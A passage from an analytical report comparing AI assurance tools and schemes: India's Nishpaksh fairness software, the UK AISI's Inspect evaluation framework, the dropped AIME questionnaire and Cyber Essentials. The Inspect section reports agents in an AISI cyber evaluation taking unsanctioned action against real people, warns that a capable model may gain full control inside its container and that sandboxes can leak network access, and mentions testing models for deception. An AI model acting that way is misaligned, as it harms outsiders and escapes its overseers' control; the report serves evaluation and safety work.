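| Equalised odds: sum of the sizes of those two gaps | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.273 |

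The paper concludes that the baseline comes closest to equal treatment, but the baseline's gaps are wider than the race bias model's on all five measures. The 2022 formula would give the "fair" model a score of about 0.62 and the race bias model about 0.82. The table doesn't specify whether the baseline's gaps are between races or sexes, so the discrepancy may arise because the columns describe different attributes. If so, the columns aren't comparable.

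The last row also contradicts the paper's definitions. Equalised odds is defined as the sum of two gaps and average odds as their average, so equalised odds should be at least twice as large, but the two are the same size in the table.

Prakash and colleagues also changed the formulas. They divide the privileged group's rate by the other group's, so the phone company's ratio becomes 1.43 instead of 0.70. This alone would lower its Fairness Score from 0.75 to 0.67. More seriously, their Bias Index measures distance from a "fair" baseline model instead of from the ideal value, so a model with the same gaps as its baseline would get a perfect score. These may be errors only in the paper. But if the software uses the same formulas, an auditor using Nishpaksh and another using the 2022 formula could rate the same product differently.

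Even flawless results on COMPAS would reveal little about Indian telecoms. The dataset has no information on caste or Indian regions, so the trial couldn't test the India-specific features that the paper lists among its contributions. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene also worry about telecoms AI that allocates network capacity unfairly by place or type of handset, and such a model may not produce a simple yes-or-no prediction. COMPAS can show that the software runs on a familiar dataset and, with cleaner results, could show that it detects known gaps.

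A trial on one Indian operator's records would be much more informative. In its comments on the draft standard, the Indian technology industry body nasscom (2023) similarly suggested that TEC test the draft with the telecoms regulator and on the government's own AI tools, such as the one for income-tax assessment.

### Where the data go

Prakash and colleagues do not say where Nishpaksh processes a firm's data, and neither does IIIT Delhi on its project page. The source code is on GitHub, and the dashboard uses Streamlit, a software package that normally runs on the machine where the user starts it. A firm can therefore presumably run Nishpaksh in-house without revealing anything to outsiders. If it used a copy on someone else's server, it would send its customers' records, including the sensitive attributes, to that server.

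A certificate would require more disclosure, because under the 2022 procedure the certifying agency checks the training data before it tests the model. Agarwal and colleagues expected that some developers would refuse to share their data. In that case the agency skips the check, tests the model on data as close to unbiased as possible, and notes the omission on the certificate. This seems a reasonable compromise, although the buyer then learns less about why a model is biased. The paper also suggests that the law could require disclosure for some uses.

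BSA (2023), a software lobby group whose members include IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce, opposed outside audits and asked TEC to rely on self-assessment. It argued that auditors might misuse personal data, that no professional body trained or supervised them, and that the quality of an audit would probably depend on its price. It also thought fixed scoring rules would add unnecessary costs. BSA's members sell AI products and would rather not pay for audits, but the complaint about auditors was fair in 2023. Agarwal and Nene mention proposals for universities to do the audits, on the grounds that they are less likely to have commercial conflicts of interest.

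### Language models and TRACK-LLM

The standard and Nishpaksh cover only tabular data and supervised learning, so they can test the phone company's credit model but not its chatbot. The software counts each group's approvals, but a chatbot might give rural customers vaguer answers about instalments, a difference that no column in a table records. The chatbot may have no record of where a customer lives and respond instead to a name or a turn of phrase. Singapore dealt with the same limit by building a separate toolkit for LLMs.

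Agarwal, Kumar and Nene propose extending the Indian standard to images, text and LLMs. For images, one method converts visible features into a table that the existing measures can handle. For text, they suggest swapping "he" and "she" throughout a test set and checking whether the system performs equally well on both versions. They also recommend tests on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. One test checks whether "engineer" is closer to "he" than to "she".

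For LLMs, the paper adds two kinds of test. The first compares the probabilities the model assigns to two sentences that differ only in the group they mention. In the second, the model writes text and another program checks it for hostile language or for words that appear more often with one group. The phone company could use the second kind on its chatbot, because that test needs only the chatbot's replies. The tests on embeddings and probabilities require access to the model's internal numbers, which the chatbot's supplier may not provide. The paper's examples are also mostly about gender in English, and a chatbot in India may have to answer in several other languages.

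TRACK-LLM (Transparency, Risk Assessment, Context and Knowledge for Large Language Models) is a separate project to test LLM applications, which the private university Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham is developing with TEC. The university's page, *TRACK-LLM*, describes a framework for examining whether people can trace how an application reached its output, whether they have enough information about its limits, what risks it creates, whether its answers suit the context, and whether its facts are reliable. It would assess each application separately, even if several run on the same LLM, because a wrong answer from a health assistant does more harm than one from a writing assistant. This approach is sensible, but the page includes no test questions, scoring rules or software.

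In October 2024, the government selected TRACK-LLM as one of eight projects from more than 2,000 proposals. It was still under development in August 2026, and Amrita warns on its page that TRACK-LLM should not be treated as a form of certification. Limited funding may be one reason for the slow progress. The project belongs to the "Safe & Trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme. According to IMPRI's *Accessing AI Data*, this part has 20.46 crore rupees (roughly $2 million), about 0.2% of the mission's total of 10,371.92 crore. By July 2026, that money had to support 13 projects.

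### Downloads, certificates and purchasing rules

Nishpaksh had four downloads and 1,100 views by 17 November 2026 on AIKosh, the Indian government's portal for AI datasets, models and tools. Eight modules of a "Responsible AI Toolkit" on the same portal had between 3 and 58 downloads each, with a median of nine or ten. The most downloaded module detects made-up answers from LLMs, and the fairness module had 17 downloads. The portal's list doesn't name the toolkit's builder, so the toolkit may not be a government tool.

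The four downloads from AIKosh surely understate the interest in Nishpaksh. According to Vikaspedia, a public information site, only registered users can download from AIKosh, while anyone can copy the code from GitHub. A developer who found Nishpaksh on AIKosh may well have gone to GitHub for it. Even so, the AIKosh figures are not evidence that many firms use it.

Neither the portal's list nor IIIT Delhi's project page names a firm that has used Nishpaksh. Certification was also at an early stage. In September 2025, Agarwal and Nene wrote that certificates were under discussion and that the proposals might need policy support. They added that developers who test their own systems generally don't issue themselves certificates. A phone company with a good score would therefore have had no recognised certificate to show a buyer.

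The government could create demand for fairness testing through its rules for telecoms equipment, which must be tested and certified. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) recommends adding fairness, robustness and security risks to those tests for equipment that uses AI, which suggests that the tests didn't yet cover fairness. If the government did this, equipment makers would have to test for fairness to sell their products, and Nishpaksh would be an obvious tool for any model that uses tabular data.

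## Inspect, the British government's open-source software for testing language models

Inspect is a free software package that programmers can use to test large language models and agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published the code in May 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Firms run Inspect on their own machines, as they do with AI Verify and Nishpaksh. Unlike Nishpaksh, it covers chatbots. Inspect produces scores and detailed logs, but the firm has to decide what counts as a pass.

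### Building a test for a chatbot

According to AISI's documentation, a test in Inspect has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a table of questions and target answers, the solver is the procedure that gets an answer from the model, and the scorer compares that answer with the target.

The small lender could test its website chatbot this way. One row of its table might contain the question "Can I repay my loan early?" and the target "Yes, for a fee of one month's interest". The solver would put the lender's standing instructions before the question and send both to the LLM. A more complex solver could run a conversation over several turns, or prompt the model to criticise and revise its first answer.

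Choosing the scorer takes more thought. Inspect can match text exactly, which works for multiple-choice questions but not for a chatbot's free-form replies. A model can grade those by judging whether each answer agrees with the target. Unless the user names another model, the model under test grades its own work, and the lender should probably change that setting. A lenient grader can inflate the score. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time and the grader accepts 30% of its wrong answers, the score will be 93%, and asking more questions won't correct it. The analysts would have to mark a sample of answers by hand to detect the error.

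AISI's example of a test with brief factual questions has fewer than twenty lines of Python and runs with one typed command. The analyst can then read each reply and its grade in a browser viewer.

Firms can also start from Inspect Evals, a companion collection of ready-made tests on subjects such as coding, reasoning and general knowledge. It began with dozens of tests in November 2024 and had more than 200 by June 2026. These save a lot of work when firms compare models, but none will include the lender's repayment fees. Well-known tests can also have serious flaws. Hugging Face cites the original version of τ-bench, a customer-service test for agents, in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

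### Isolating an agent

Testing an agent usually also requires an isolated environment, because the agent runs commands that nobody knows in advance. In one of AISI's examples, a "capture the flag" exercise, Inspect gives the model a small Linux machine and instructions to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The model reasons about what to try, runs a command, reads the result and tries again. It gets up to three attempts at an answer, and the scorer checks whether the answer contains the flag.

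The Linux machine is a Docker container, which the firm can delete afterwards. Each task runs in its own container, so one run can't interfere with another. Inspect runs outside the container and sends in the commands that the model requests. For riskier tests, AISI also offers an add-on that uses full virtual machines, which isolate the agent more strongly.

A user can weaken this protection by accident. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, the container that Inspect sets up by default has no network access. But if users write their own container settings, these replace the defaults, and the agent has internet access unless the user turns it off. Custom tools can also reach the internet, because their code runs outside the container. Users are responsible for their own security updates, and AISI warns that a capable model may gain full control inside its container.

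Even specialists can fail to stop a test from affecting the real world. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Most firms' agents do tasks such as booking travel or sorting invoices, and a test of these is more likely to send a real email or delete a real file by accident.

### What leaves the firm's machines

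Inspect runs on the firm's computer and, by default, writes its logs to a folder there. A firm doesn't have to show AISI anything. The data that other companies receive depends on where the models and containers run.

| Part of the test | Where it runs | What another company receives |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect and its logs | The firm's machines | Nothing |
| A provider's model, such as one from OpenAI | The provider's servers | The instructions, the questions and whatever an agent reads during its task |
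| A provider's model as grader | The provider's servers | The answers and the targets |
| A model that the firm hosts | The firm's machines | Nothing |
| An agent's container | The firm's machines, or a cloud service if the firm prefers | Nothing, or the container's files and commands if it is in the cloud |

If the same provider supplies the chatbot's model and the grader, it receives both the test questions and the expected answers, and it may store them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, gives a default data retention period of 30 days for safety monitoring. The lender can probably accept this, as it could with Moonshot, but a hospital whose test cases come from patient records might not. The hospital could run the whole test on a model on its own machines, which Inspect supports, but the result is useful only if the hospital's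 product runs on that model too.

### Running costs

Inspect is free, but the models usually aren't. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one, and they charge more for output, which the model writes, than for input, which it reads. The cost of a test is roughly

questions × repeats × tokens per run × price per token.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. Anthropic charged the same for Claude Fable 5.2 as OpenAI did for Astra. The table applies these prices to a test of the lender's chatbot and a test of an agent that does long tasks, assuming that input makes up a third of the chatbot's tokens and 95% of the agent's. An agent reads far more than it writes because the model typically has to reread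 the record of the task at every step.

| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the test | 500 questions × 5 repeats × 3,000 tokens | 100 tasks × 5 repeats × 2 million tokens |
| Total tokens | 7.5 million | 1 billion |
| Cost with GPT-6.2 Sol | $55 | $2,400 |
| Cost with GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $220 | $9,600 |

The lender can therefore test its chatbot for far less than a single test of the agent costs. The agent's bill would fall if the provider stored text that the model had recently read. For Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store text for half an hour and $0.40 per million to reread it. If nine-tenths of the agent's input were charged at the lower rate and the rest at the higher one, the test would cost about $3,300.

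Published costs vary even more. Hugging Face cites the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents on standard terms, which spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks. That is under $2 an attempt, compared with $19 for the agent in the table, so a two-million-token task is heavy by that standard. Running everything on the leaderboard eight times would have cost around $320,000. At the other extreme, PaperBench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce twenty machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 a pass, or $475 a paper, including $66 for a model to grade the work.

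Spending more doesn't reliably get a better agent. On a test of web browsing, one combination of model and agent software cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. A finding like that could save a firm choosing an agent far more than the test costs.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose the lender's chatbot answers 90% of its 500 questions correctly. The 95% margin of error is

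1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6 points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it to 1.3 points takes four times as many, 2,000. With five repeats, the bill on Astra then rises from $220 to $880.

Repeating questions can't reliably replace adding new ones. If the chatbot gets the same questions right every time, five repeats cost five times as much as one and leave the margin of error at 2.6 points. If it instead has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly each time it is asked, the 2,500 answers are as good as answers to 2,500 separate questions, and the margin drops to about 1.2 points. Real chatbots will be somewhere in between. Repeats are still useful for checking consistency, because a customer who asks about early repayment twice should get the same answer both times.

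Precision quickly becomes expensive when testing agents. With 100 tasks and a 90% success rate, the margin of error is 5.9 points. Matching the chatbot's 2.6 points would take 500 tasks, so someone would have to write 400 more. Running all 500 five times each on Astra without stored text would cost $48,000.

AISI has released optstop, an add-on for Inspect that reduces the waste. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, it tracks the range in which the model's true score probably lies and stops the test when that range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. It requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, since a single rare success may be what the tester is looking for. In AISI's trials it cut between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the estimated scores. The accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*, gives the plan as 200 questions with ten repeats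 each, or 2,000 runs, so between 60 and 860 remained. Ten repeats is a lot, and AISI accepts that the savings would be smaller with fewer. The trials also used public benchmarks such as mathematics and writing tests, so they are weak evidence about long agent tasks, where a firm most needs the savings.

Users can also limit the messages, tokens, time or money that each attempt uses. AISI has found that such limits can make capable agents look weaker than they are, and some of the hardest tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens. This is a problem for a government that wants to know the worst a model could do, but a firm can set the limit at whatever its product will use to serve a customer.

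The lender's biggest expense is likely to be staff time. If an analyst needs five minutes to write each question and check its answer against the loan terms, 500 questions take about 42 hours and 2,000 take more than four working weeks. But the lender can reuse the questions whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

### Who has adopted Inspect

The best-documented adopter is Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced AI models for deceptive behaviour. It had already run tens of thousands of samples on its own testing framework. After a three-month trial of Inspect, it decided to abandon that framework and build all its new tests on Inspect. In June 2026, AISI reported that Apollo was still doing so.

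Apollo Research was sceptical of Inspect at first. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists the drawbacks: weeks of work to move existing tests across, new bugs, slower delivery of features, and less control over the design. Apollo's own software also checked more strictly that each piece of code received the right kind of data. But Apollo wanted to share tests with partners without rewriting them each time, and to stop solving problems that everyone else was solving.

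AISI's account of Apollo's switch to Inspect is a little flattering. AISI quotes Apollo as citing features that would take months to build, namely secure environments for agents and tools for examining a model's internal workings. But Apollo had written that it expected Inspect to add those features, so it was relying on the development team as much as on the software.

Other evidence comes from AISI and organisations close to it. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which AISI published in August 2025, reports that AISI helped three organisations adopt its isolation tools: the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Apollo, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. A member of METR's technical staff called Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations, and METR has built a platform on top of it for running large tests in the cloud. AISI also says that other,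 unnamed government institutions use Inspect and that more than 240 people have contributed to its code.

Among AI developers, Anthropic is the clearest case of a company using Inspect, although it does so indirectly. In October 2025 it released Petri, a free tool in which one model plays a user and tries to draw out bad behaviour, such as deception, from the model under test. Another model then scores the conversations. The Decoder reported that Petri builds on Inspect. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessments, which check for unwanted behaviour, for every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is repeated use in an important decision, but it doesn't show that Anthropic runs its other tests on Inspect.

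AISI, which tests some models before their release, has also used Anthropic's tool Petri, running an early version on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that the results look independent of any developer. The current version is Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. J.J. Allaire, who created Inspect at AISI, founded Meridian Labs, and the two organisations now develop Inspect together. Having a second developer may help Inspect survive a government budget cut, though AISI no longer has sole control of it.

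### Why specialists took it up

AISI runs many of its evaluations of frontier models on Inspect, which probably helped outside users a great deal, because its engineers have their own reasons to fix the bugs those users encounter. Apollo often got good answers to complicated questions within minutes or hours, and some features it requested were ready the next morning. Few free software packages come with such support, and AISI could hardly offer it to thousands of firms.

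Outsiders can also add to the software. AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists 26 add-ons, 12 of which come from neither AISI nor Meridian Labs. METR, Hugging Face, Canada's Vector Institute and the safety group Redwood Research each made one. These contributions are a sign of healthy use, because people rarely extend software they don't need. But this openness can't fully explain Inspect's adoption, because AI Verify and Moonshot are also open source, and Moonshot also accepts users' own tests.

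The projects differ more clearly in how quickly they change. Inspect was at version 0.3.224 on 20 May 2026 (AISI, *inspect-ai 0.3.224*, 2026) and at 0.3.271 on 26 September (AISI, *inspect-ai 0.3.271*, 2026). If AISI released every number in between, a new version appeared about every three days. By November the documentation used GPT-6 models in its examples, and Inspect could connect to more than 20 model providers. AI Verify's guide, by contrast, still names software releases from early 2023. Inspect users should record which version they ran, since scores from May and September may not be comparable.

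Users' expertise may explain the adoption of Inspect better than any of its features. Apollo and METR already employed programmers to write tests, and had reason to rerun them all for each new frontier model, so a few weeks spent learning Inspect benefit them many times over. The lender has one chatbot and two analysts with other work to do. The effects of expertise and features are hard to separate, because a tool that specialists build for their own use is likely to suit other specialists, and specialists also publish their methods more often than banks do.

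### Whether ordinary deployers use it

There is almost no public evidence that ordinary deployers use Inspect. AISI says that companies use it, but the organisations it names are specialist testers. None of the add-ons comes from a bank, a retailer or a hospital. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* has two entries for Inspect. The older one includes start-ups among the intended users, but neither lists any use cases.

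Inspect was never aimed mainly at ordinary firms. Allaire (2024) wrote in *Case Study* that it was meant to encourage collaboration on AI safety testing, "particularly within the public sector". Its package record lists the intended audience as science, research and developers. But some deployers may well be using it unnoticed, since the licence lets anyone run it without registering.

The programming is less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. AISI now publishes the documentation in a form that language models can read, and Meridian Labs offers a plug-in that lets coding agents monitor tests and analyse the results. An analyst who barely knows Python could describe the chatbot test in English and have an agent write it. The analyst would still need to check the code, because an error in the scorer can produce a wrong score that looks plausible.

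Larger tests need more than Inspect. AISI's "Engineering Playbook", published in June 2026, describes the rest of its equipment: secure places to run untrusted code, a system for auditing and paying for calls to model providers, and computers big enough to host large models. AISI noted that every team attempting serious evaluation had been building this from scratch. A lender with a question-and-answer chatbot needs almost none of it, but a firm that wants to let agents act on its accounts probably needs much of it.

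The lender's harder problem is deciding what to test for. Inspect will run any test the lender's analysts can write, but it doesn't include guidance on which risks matter for a loan chatbot. They might do better to start with Moonshot, whose newer version comes with tests for four common risks, and turn to Inspect when they begin using agents.

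## AI Management Essentials and Cyber Essentials, Britain's low-cost checks for small firms

AI Management Essentials (AIME) was a free questionnaire meant to help small British firms check how well they manage the AI they build or use. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a draft for comment in November 2024 and dropped the project in February 2026. Firms that use Inspect have to decide what to test, whereas AIME began with the more basic question of whether anyone at the firm keeps track of its AI systems.

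Britain has had a cheap cybersecurity check for small firms, the government-backed Cyber Essentials certificate, since 2014. Organisations now obtain more than 46,000 certificates a year. The scheme's record is much better documented than that of any AI testing tool, so it is a useful guide to what AIME might have achieved.

### Fifty-four questions about management

The consultation draft of DSIT's *AI Management Essentials* (2024) has 54 multiple-choice questions in ten sections. DSIT distilled them from three much longer documents: the international AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, and the EU AI Act. Completing the questionnaire doesn't prove compliance with any of them or earn a certificate.

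The first three sections cover a firm's record of its AI systems, its AI policy and its approach to fairness. The next five cover risks, including impact assessments, training data, bias and data protection. The last two cover how people can report problems and what documentation the firm gives customers and others.

None of the questions tests whether a model works. One question, for example, is whether the firm has mechanisms for detecting unfair outcomes. The small lender could truthfully tick "Yes, for all" whether it ran AI Verify on its credit model every month or had an analyst occasionally look through a spreadsheet of refusals.

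Some of the questions would still have been useful to the lender. One is whether the firm has defined when it would stop using an AI system. The lender should probably settle this before its chatbot starts wrongly promising loans, and doing so takes an afternoon and no software.

Other questions were almost impossible to answer. One was whether a firm that buys AI from others has records of the full extent of the data used to train it. The lender cannot find this out for the LLM behind its chatbot, so it can truthfully answer only "Not for any", the same answer a careless firm would give.

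A firm that answers "no" can often skip the follow-up questions, so one with almost nothing in place would finish after about 26 questions. If the lender answered all 54 and took ten minutes over each, the form would take nine hours. Doing what the questions imply, such as assessing the risks of every system and monitoring fairness over time, would be more work than filling in the form. The firm discloses almost nothing, because it can complete the form on paper and keep it.

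DSIT also planned a rating for each section and a list of recommended actions, but never published them. These would have mattered more to a small firm than the questions, because a firm that discovers it has no AI policy next needs to know what to put in one.

### Why the government dropped it

The consultation closed in January 2025 with 65 responses. According to DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026), which contains the government's reply, the vast majority of respondents thought the tool valuable, and most found no question entirely unnecessary. They worried less about its length than about technical terms, subjective questions, and firms that buy their AI from others and can't see how it was made.

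Some respondents found the questionnaire straightforward, while others said small firms lack the time, money and staff to answer it, let alone to introduce the practices needed for a good rating.

Respondents also wanted AI Management Essentials (AIME) to cover more, including monitoring after release, staff training, ethics and the law. The University of Southampton's *Responsible AI UK Response to the AIME Tool Consultation* is typical in asking for both clearer terms and wider coverage. It is hard to make a form both simpler and broader. Many respondents suggested separate routes through the questions, depending on a firm's size and on whether it builds AI or only uses it.

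DSIT had also suggested requiring any firm that sells AI to the government to complete AIME and show that it met a baseline. The overwhelming majority of respondents agreed that this would be a strong incentive, but most also thought it could harm competition, because big suppliers would cope with the paperwork more easily. In *Our response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials tool*, CIPD, the human-resources body, found the tool clear but wanted more support for small firms if it became part of procurement. Some respondents noted that somebody would have to audit the answers. An audit would be needed because a supplier that could lose a contract by admitting a shortcoming has a good reason to hide it.

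In February 2026 DSIT announced that it would not publish AIME and so would not require it in procurement. It planned new guidance on basic governance, aimed only at small firms that deploy AI. The decision is odd, because most of the 65 consultation respondents liked the tool, and DSIT had itself proposed an interactive version that could have adapted to firms as different as a three-person start-up and a bank. But 65 responses is a small sample, and those who respond to government consultations on AI management are presumably more interested in the subject than the average small business.

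### What British firms say stops them

The most detailed British evidence on barriers is CDEI's *Industry temperature check* (2022). CDEI held ministerial roundtables and a symposium with the trade body techUK, interviewed people from start-ups, small firms and multinationals, and ran an online survey. It looked closely at recruitment, finance, and connected and automated vehicles. Respondents chose the three most pressing barriers in their sector, and CDEI ranked the results. The table shows seven of its twelve barriers; a dash means CDEI did not identify the barrier in that sector.

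| Barrier | Recruitment | Finance | Connected vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge or skills | High | High | High |
| Lack of demand, inside or outside the firm | High | Medium | High |
| Not knowing which techniques exist | Medium | High | Low |
| Lack of signposted best practice | – | High | High |
| Regulatory uncertainty | – | High | Low |
| No way to get recognition for the effort | – | Low | High |
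| Financial cost of standards | – | – | Low |

Cost ranks near the bottom of the barriers, but the survey item covered only the cost of standards. In interviews and meetings, participants also described the labour of adopting a standard, which was a particular obstacle for small firms. The ranking is also rough because the recruitment sample was smaller, and CDEI describes regulatory uncertainty as a key barrier in that sector even though it is blank in the table.

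The lack of demand is easy to understand in recruitment, where many firms buy their software and assume the supplier has already checked it. If customers never ask for evidence, the supplier has little reason to produce any.

Small firms told CDEI that a library of free tools would help. They have since gained AI Verify, Moonshot and Inspect, among others, so a lack of free software is unlikely to be holding them back now. More plausibly, they lack people who can use it.

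More recent figures suggest that few firms manage AI risks of any kind. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of those, 24% (about 7% of all businesses) had security practices to manage the risks. The measure covers only cyber security and includes firms that had not yet adopted any AI.

The UK government's 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance puts much more weight on access to information. Assurance providers reported that they often couldn't get the information they needed, which might include a system's intended uses and limits, its training data and outputs, its algorithm and parameters, records of how the firm monitors and changes it, and documents about who is in charge. Some firms refuse because of confidentiality, while others put commercial delivery first or don't realise that their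 systems carry risks. Some can't share the information because they never recorded it, though the first section of AIME would have prompted them to start doing so.

Confidentiality isn't among the twelve barriers in CDEI's table, probably because the roadmap drew on testers' experience, while CDEI surveyed a wider group, many of whom had probably never hired a tester. A firm only has to worry about what to show a tester once it wants a test. If so, a lack of skills or demand stops most firms early on, and confidentiality concerns stop some of those that get further.

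In response, the government will have a consortium of professional bodies and others work out what information each kind of assurance requires, as a basis for guidelines. This would cost little and be quite useful to the lender, which could then refuse a request for its customers' names if a bias test didn't need them. The consortium will also draft a code of ethics and a skills framework for people who assess AI. The government also considered accrediting assurance firms, but thought the market was too immature.

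### A security certificate with a price and a record

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) owns Cyber Essentials, and a company called IASME runs it. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* page compares most cyber attacks to a thief trying the front door to see if it's unlocked. The scheme covers five controls: firewalls, secure computer settings, control over who can access what, protection against malware, and prompt security updates.

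To get the standard certificate, a firm completes an online assessment, has someone at board level sign it, and pays a private certification body to review it. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the firm's computers. Both certificates last a year.

The lender, with forty staff, would pay £440 plus VAT for standard certification, and a firm with fewer than ten staff would pay £320, according to Forensic Control (2026), a company that sells certification. Forensic Control charges firms of the lender's size £1,600 for Plus. These fees are a small part of the total cost. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which DSIT commissioned, gives survey estimates that include the cost of putting the controls in place. The table compares these estimates with take-up, as calculated in CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) from official certificate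 counts.

| Size of firm | Average full cost of certification | Certificates per 100 employers, year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 staff | £1,894 | 1.4 |
| 10 to 49 | £4,741 | 7.4 |
| 50 to 249 | £6,267 | 23.8 |
| 250 or more | £31,459 | 51.6 |

Large firms pay about 17 times as much as the smallest ones, yet they are about 36 times as likely to have a certificate, so price in pounds is a poor predictor of who takes part. Large firms have IT staff who can do the work and customers who expect a certificate, while a firm of six people may have neither.

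The scheme has grown steadily. IASME and its partners issued about 500 certificates in January 2017 and more than 3,500 in February 2024. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* gives 37,298 standard certificates for the year to March 2025, and CyberSmart counts 46,245 for the year to June 2026. Of the holders in CyberSmart's count, 15,185 went on to Plus. The official total for that year is 61,430 because the government adds the two levels together, which counts every Plus holder twice.

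CyberSmart estimates that about 85% to 90% of Cyber Essentials certificates are renewed a year later. The estimate compares the number of renewals with the number of certificates issued a year earlier and doesn't follow individual firms. Still, AI testing tools lack this kind of evidence of repeated use.

Cyber Essentials has reached few businesses, however. In late 2025, eleven years after its launch, 17% of businesses recognised the name when DSIT's interviewers mentioned it. About 5% said they held a certificate, up from 3% a year earlier. CyberSmart's figure is 3.3% of businesses with employees, and even that is too high, because one organisation can hold several certificates and some belong to charities and public bodies.

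Far more businesses, 24%, told DSIT that they had controls in all five areas. Many of them would have had firewalls and malware protection anyway, so the scheme didn't cause all of this. But the number of certificates still understates how many firms do roughly what the scheme recommends. The same would probably be true of a free AI questionnaire.

There is fairly good evidence that the controls work. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 study in which the five controls dealt with 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. Results were weaker in a 2019 study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, where the controls fully dealt with 69% of the 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one firm and partly dealt with another 29%.

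Organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims, according to the NCSC, but the certificate probably doesn't cause the whole difference. Careful firms are more likely both to get certified and to avoid attacks. Certified firms in the evaluation mostly believed they would have adopted the controls without the scheme, rating the likely extent between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10 for the five control areas, though people tend to present themselves favourably in surveys.

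Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. Among the holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 69% thought certification had made them more competitive. Certification bodies passed on the invitation, so the holders were not a random sample, and firms that disliked the scheme may not have replied. Only 8% had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage suppliers' risks, and most said this was too hard to judge.

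### What government contracts did for it

Since 2014, the British government has required Cyber Essentials for central government contracts that involve personal information or certain IT products and services. DSIT had a similar requirement in mind for AIME, so it matters how much this one has affected adoption.

In the survey, 35% of Cyber Essentials holders gave "a contractual requirement" as their main reason for first getting certified. In its summary, Pye Tait Consulting attributes these certifications to government contracts, which overstates the finding because the requirement could equally have come from a contract with a private company. Another 17% of holders cited a customer's requirement, 19% wanted to reassure customers, and 16% wanted to improve their own security.

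Firms also give a reason each time they apply for a certificate. In the year to June 2026, the reason was a government contract for about 11% of the certificates issued and a commercial contract for 12%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the survey's, because the survey asked about a firm's first certificate and most applicants in any given year are renewing. A firm might first certify to win a contract and later renew because its customers have come to expect it.

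Most of the growth in Cyber Essentials certificates since 2023 has come from firms seeking them for reasons other than government contracts. Between the third quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2026, certificates for government contracts rose by 21%, from 1,092 to 1,320 a quarter, while all certificates rose by 59%. Those that firms sought to give customers confidence more than doubled.

The government requirement plausibly created a base of certified firms and assessors, and private buyers then began to use the certificate because it was already available. About 15% of certificate holders in the evaluation required their own suppliers to have it and planned to continue, and 61% were more likely to choose a supplier that had it. But private demand might have grown without the rule, and the evaluation had no comparison that could show whether it would have. CyberSmart also warns that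 a firm that gets certified to reassure its customers may be under much the same pressure as one whose contract requires it.

Either way, a buyer who required AIME would have received only the supplier's assessment of itself. The Cyber Essentials rule was workable partly because an outside assessor has to approve the certificate.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Cyber Essentials works partly because it has few controls and they are nearly the same for everyone. A law firm and a lighting manufacturer both need to install security updates, and an assessor can check whether they have. The details do change. In *5 cyber essentials every business needs in 2026*, East Midlands Growth Hub warned firms of an April 2026 revision with clearer rules on cloud services and stricter ones on authentication and updates. Some certificate holders complained to Pye Tait Consulting that recertifying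 gets harder every year. But the five headings have stayed the same, and a firm that met them last year usually knows what it has to do next.

Nobody has a list of controls like this for AI. No control for unfairness is as simple as installing an update. The lender's credit model, its chatbot and an agent that could approve loans would also each need different tests. The UK government warns in the roadmap that certifying assurance processes now could imply a consensus that doesn't exist.

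A firm also has less control over its AI than over its laptops. The lender can configure its own firewall, but it can't examine or retrain the LLM behind its chatbot, and the provider may replace the model at any time. An annual AI check could be largely irrelevant by the end of the year, while a Cyber Essentials check would be only slightly out of date.

Firms also have a weaker selfish reason to buy an AI check than a security check. Criminals may steal the lender's money if it neglects its security, but an unfair credit model mostly harms the people wrongly refused loans, who may never find out. Adoption of AI checks would therefore depend more on requirements from customers, insurers or regulators.

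But parts of AI management are as simple and stable as the five controls. Any firm can list its AI systems, make somebody responsible for each, decide when it would switch one off, and keep a log of complaints. These steps will still make sense when the models have changed completely. An assessor could check them for a few hundred pounds, and the certificate would give a buyer evidence that the lender pays attention to its AI, though not that the credit model is fair.

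### Whether free tools undercut private testers

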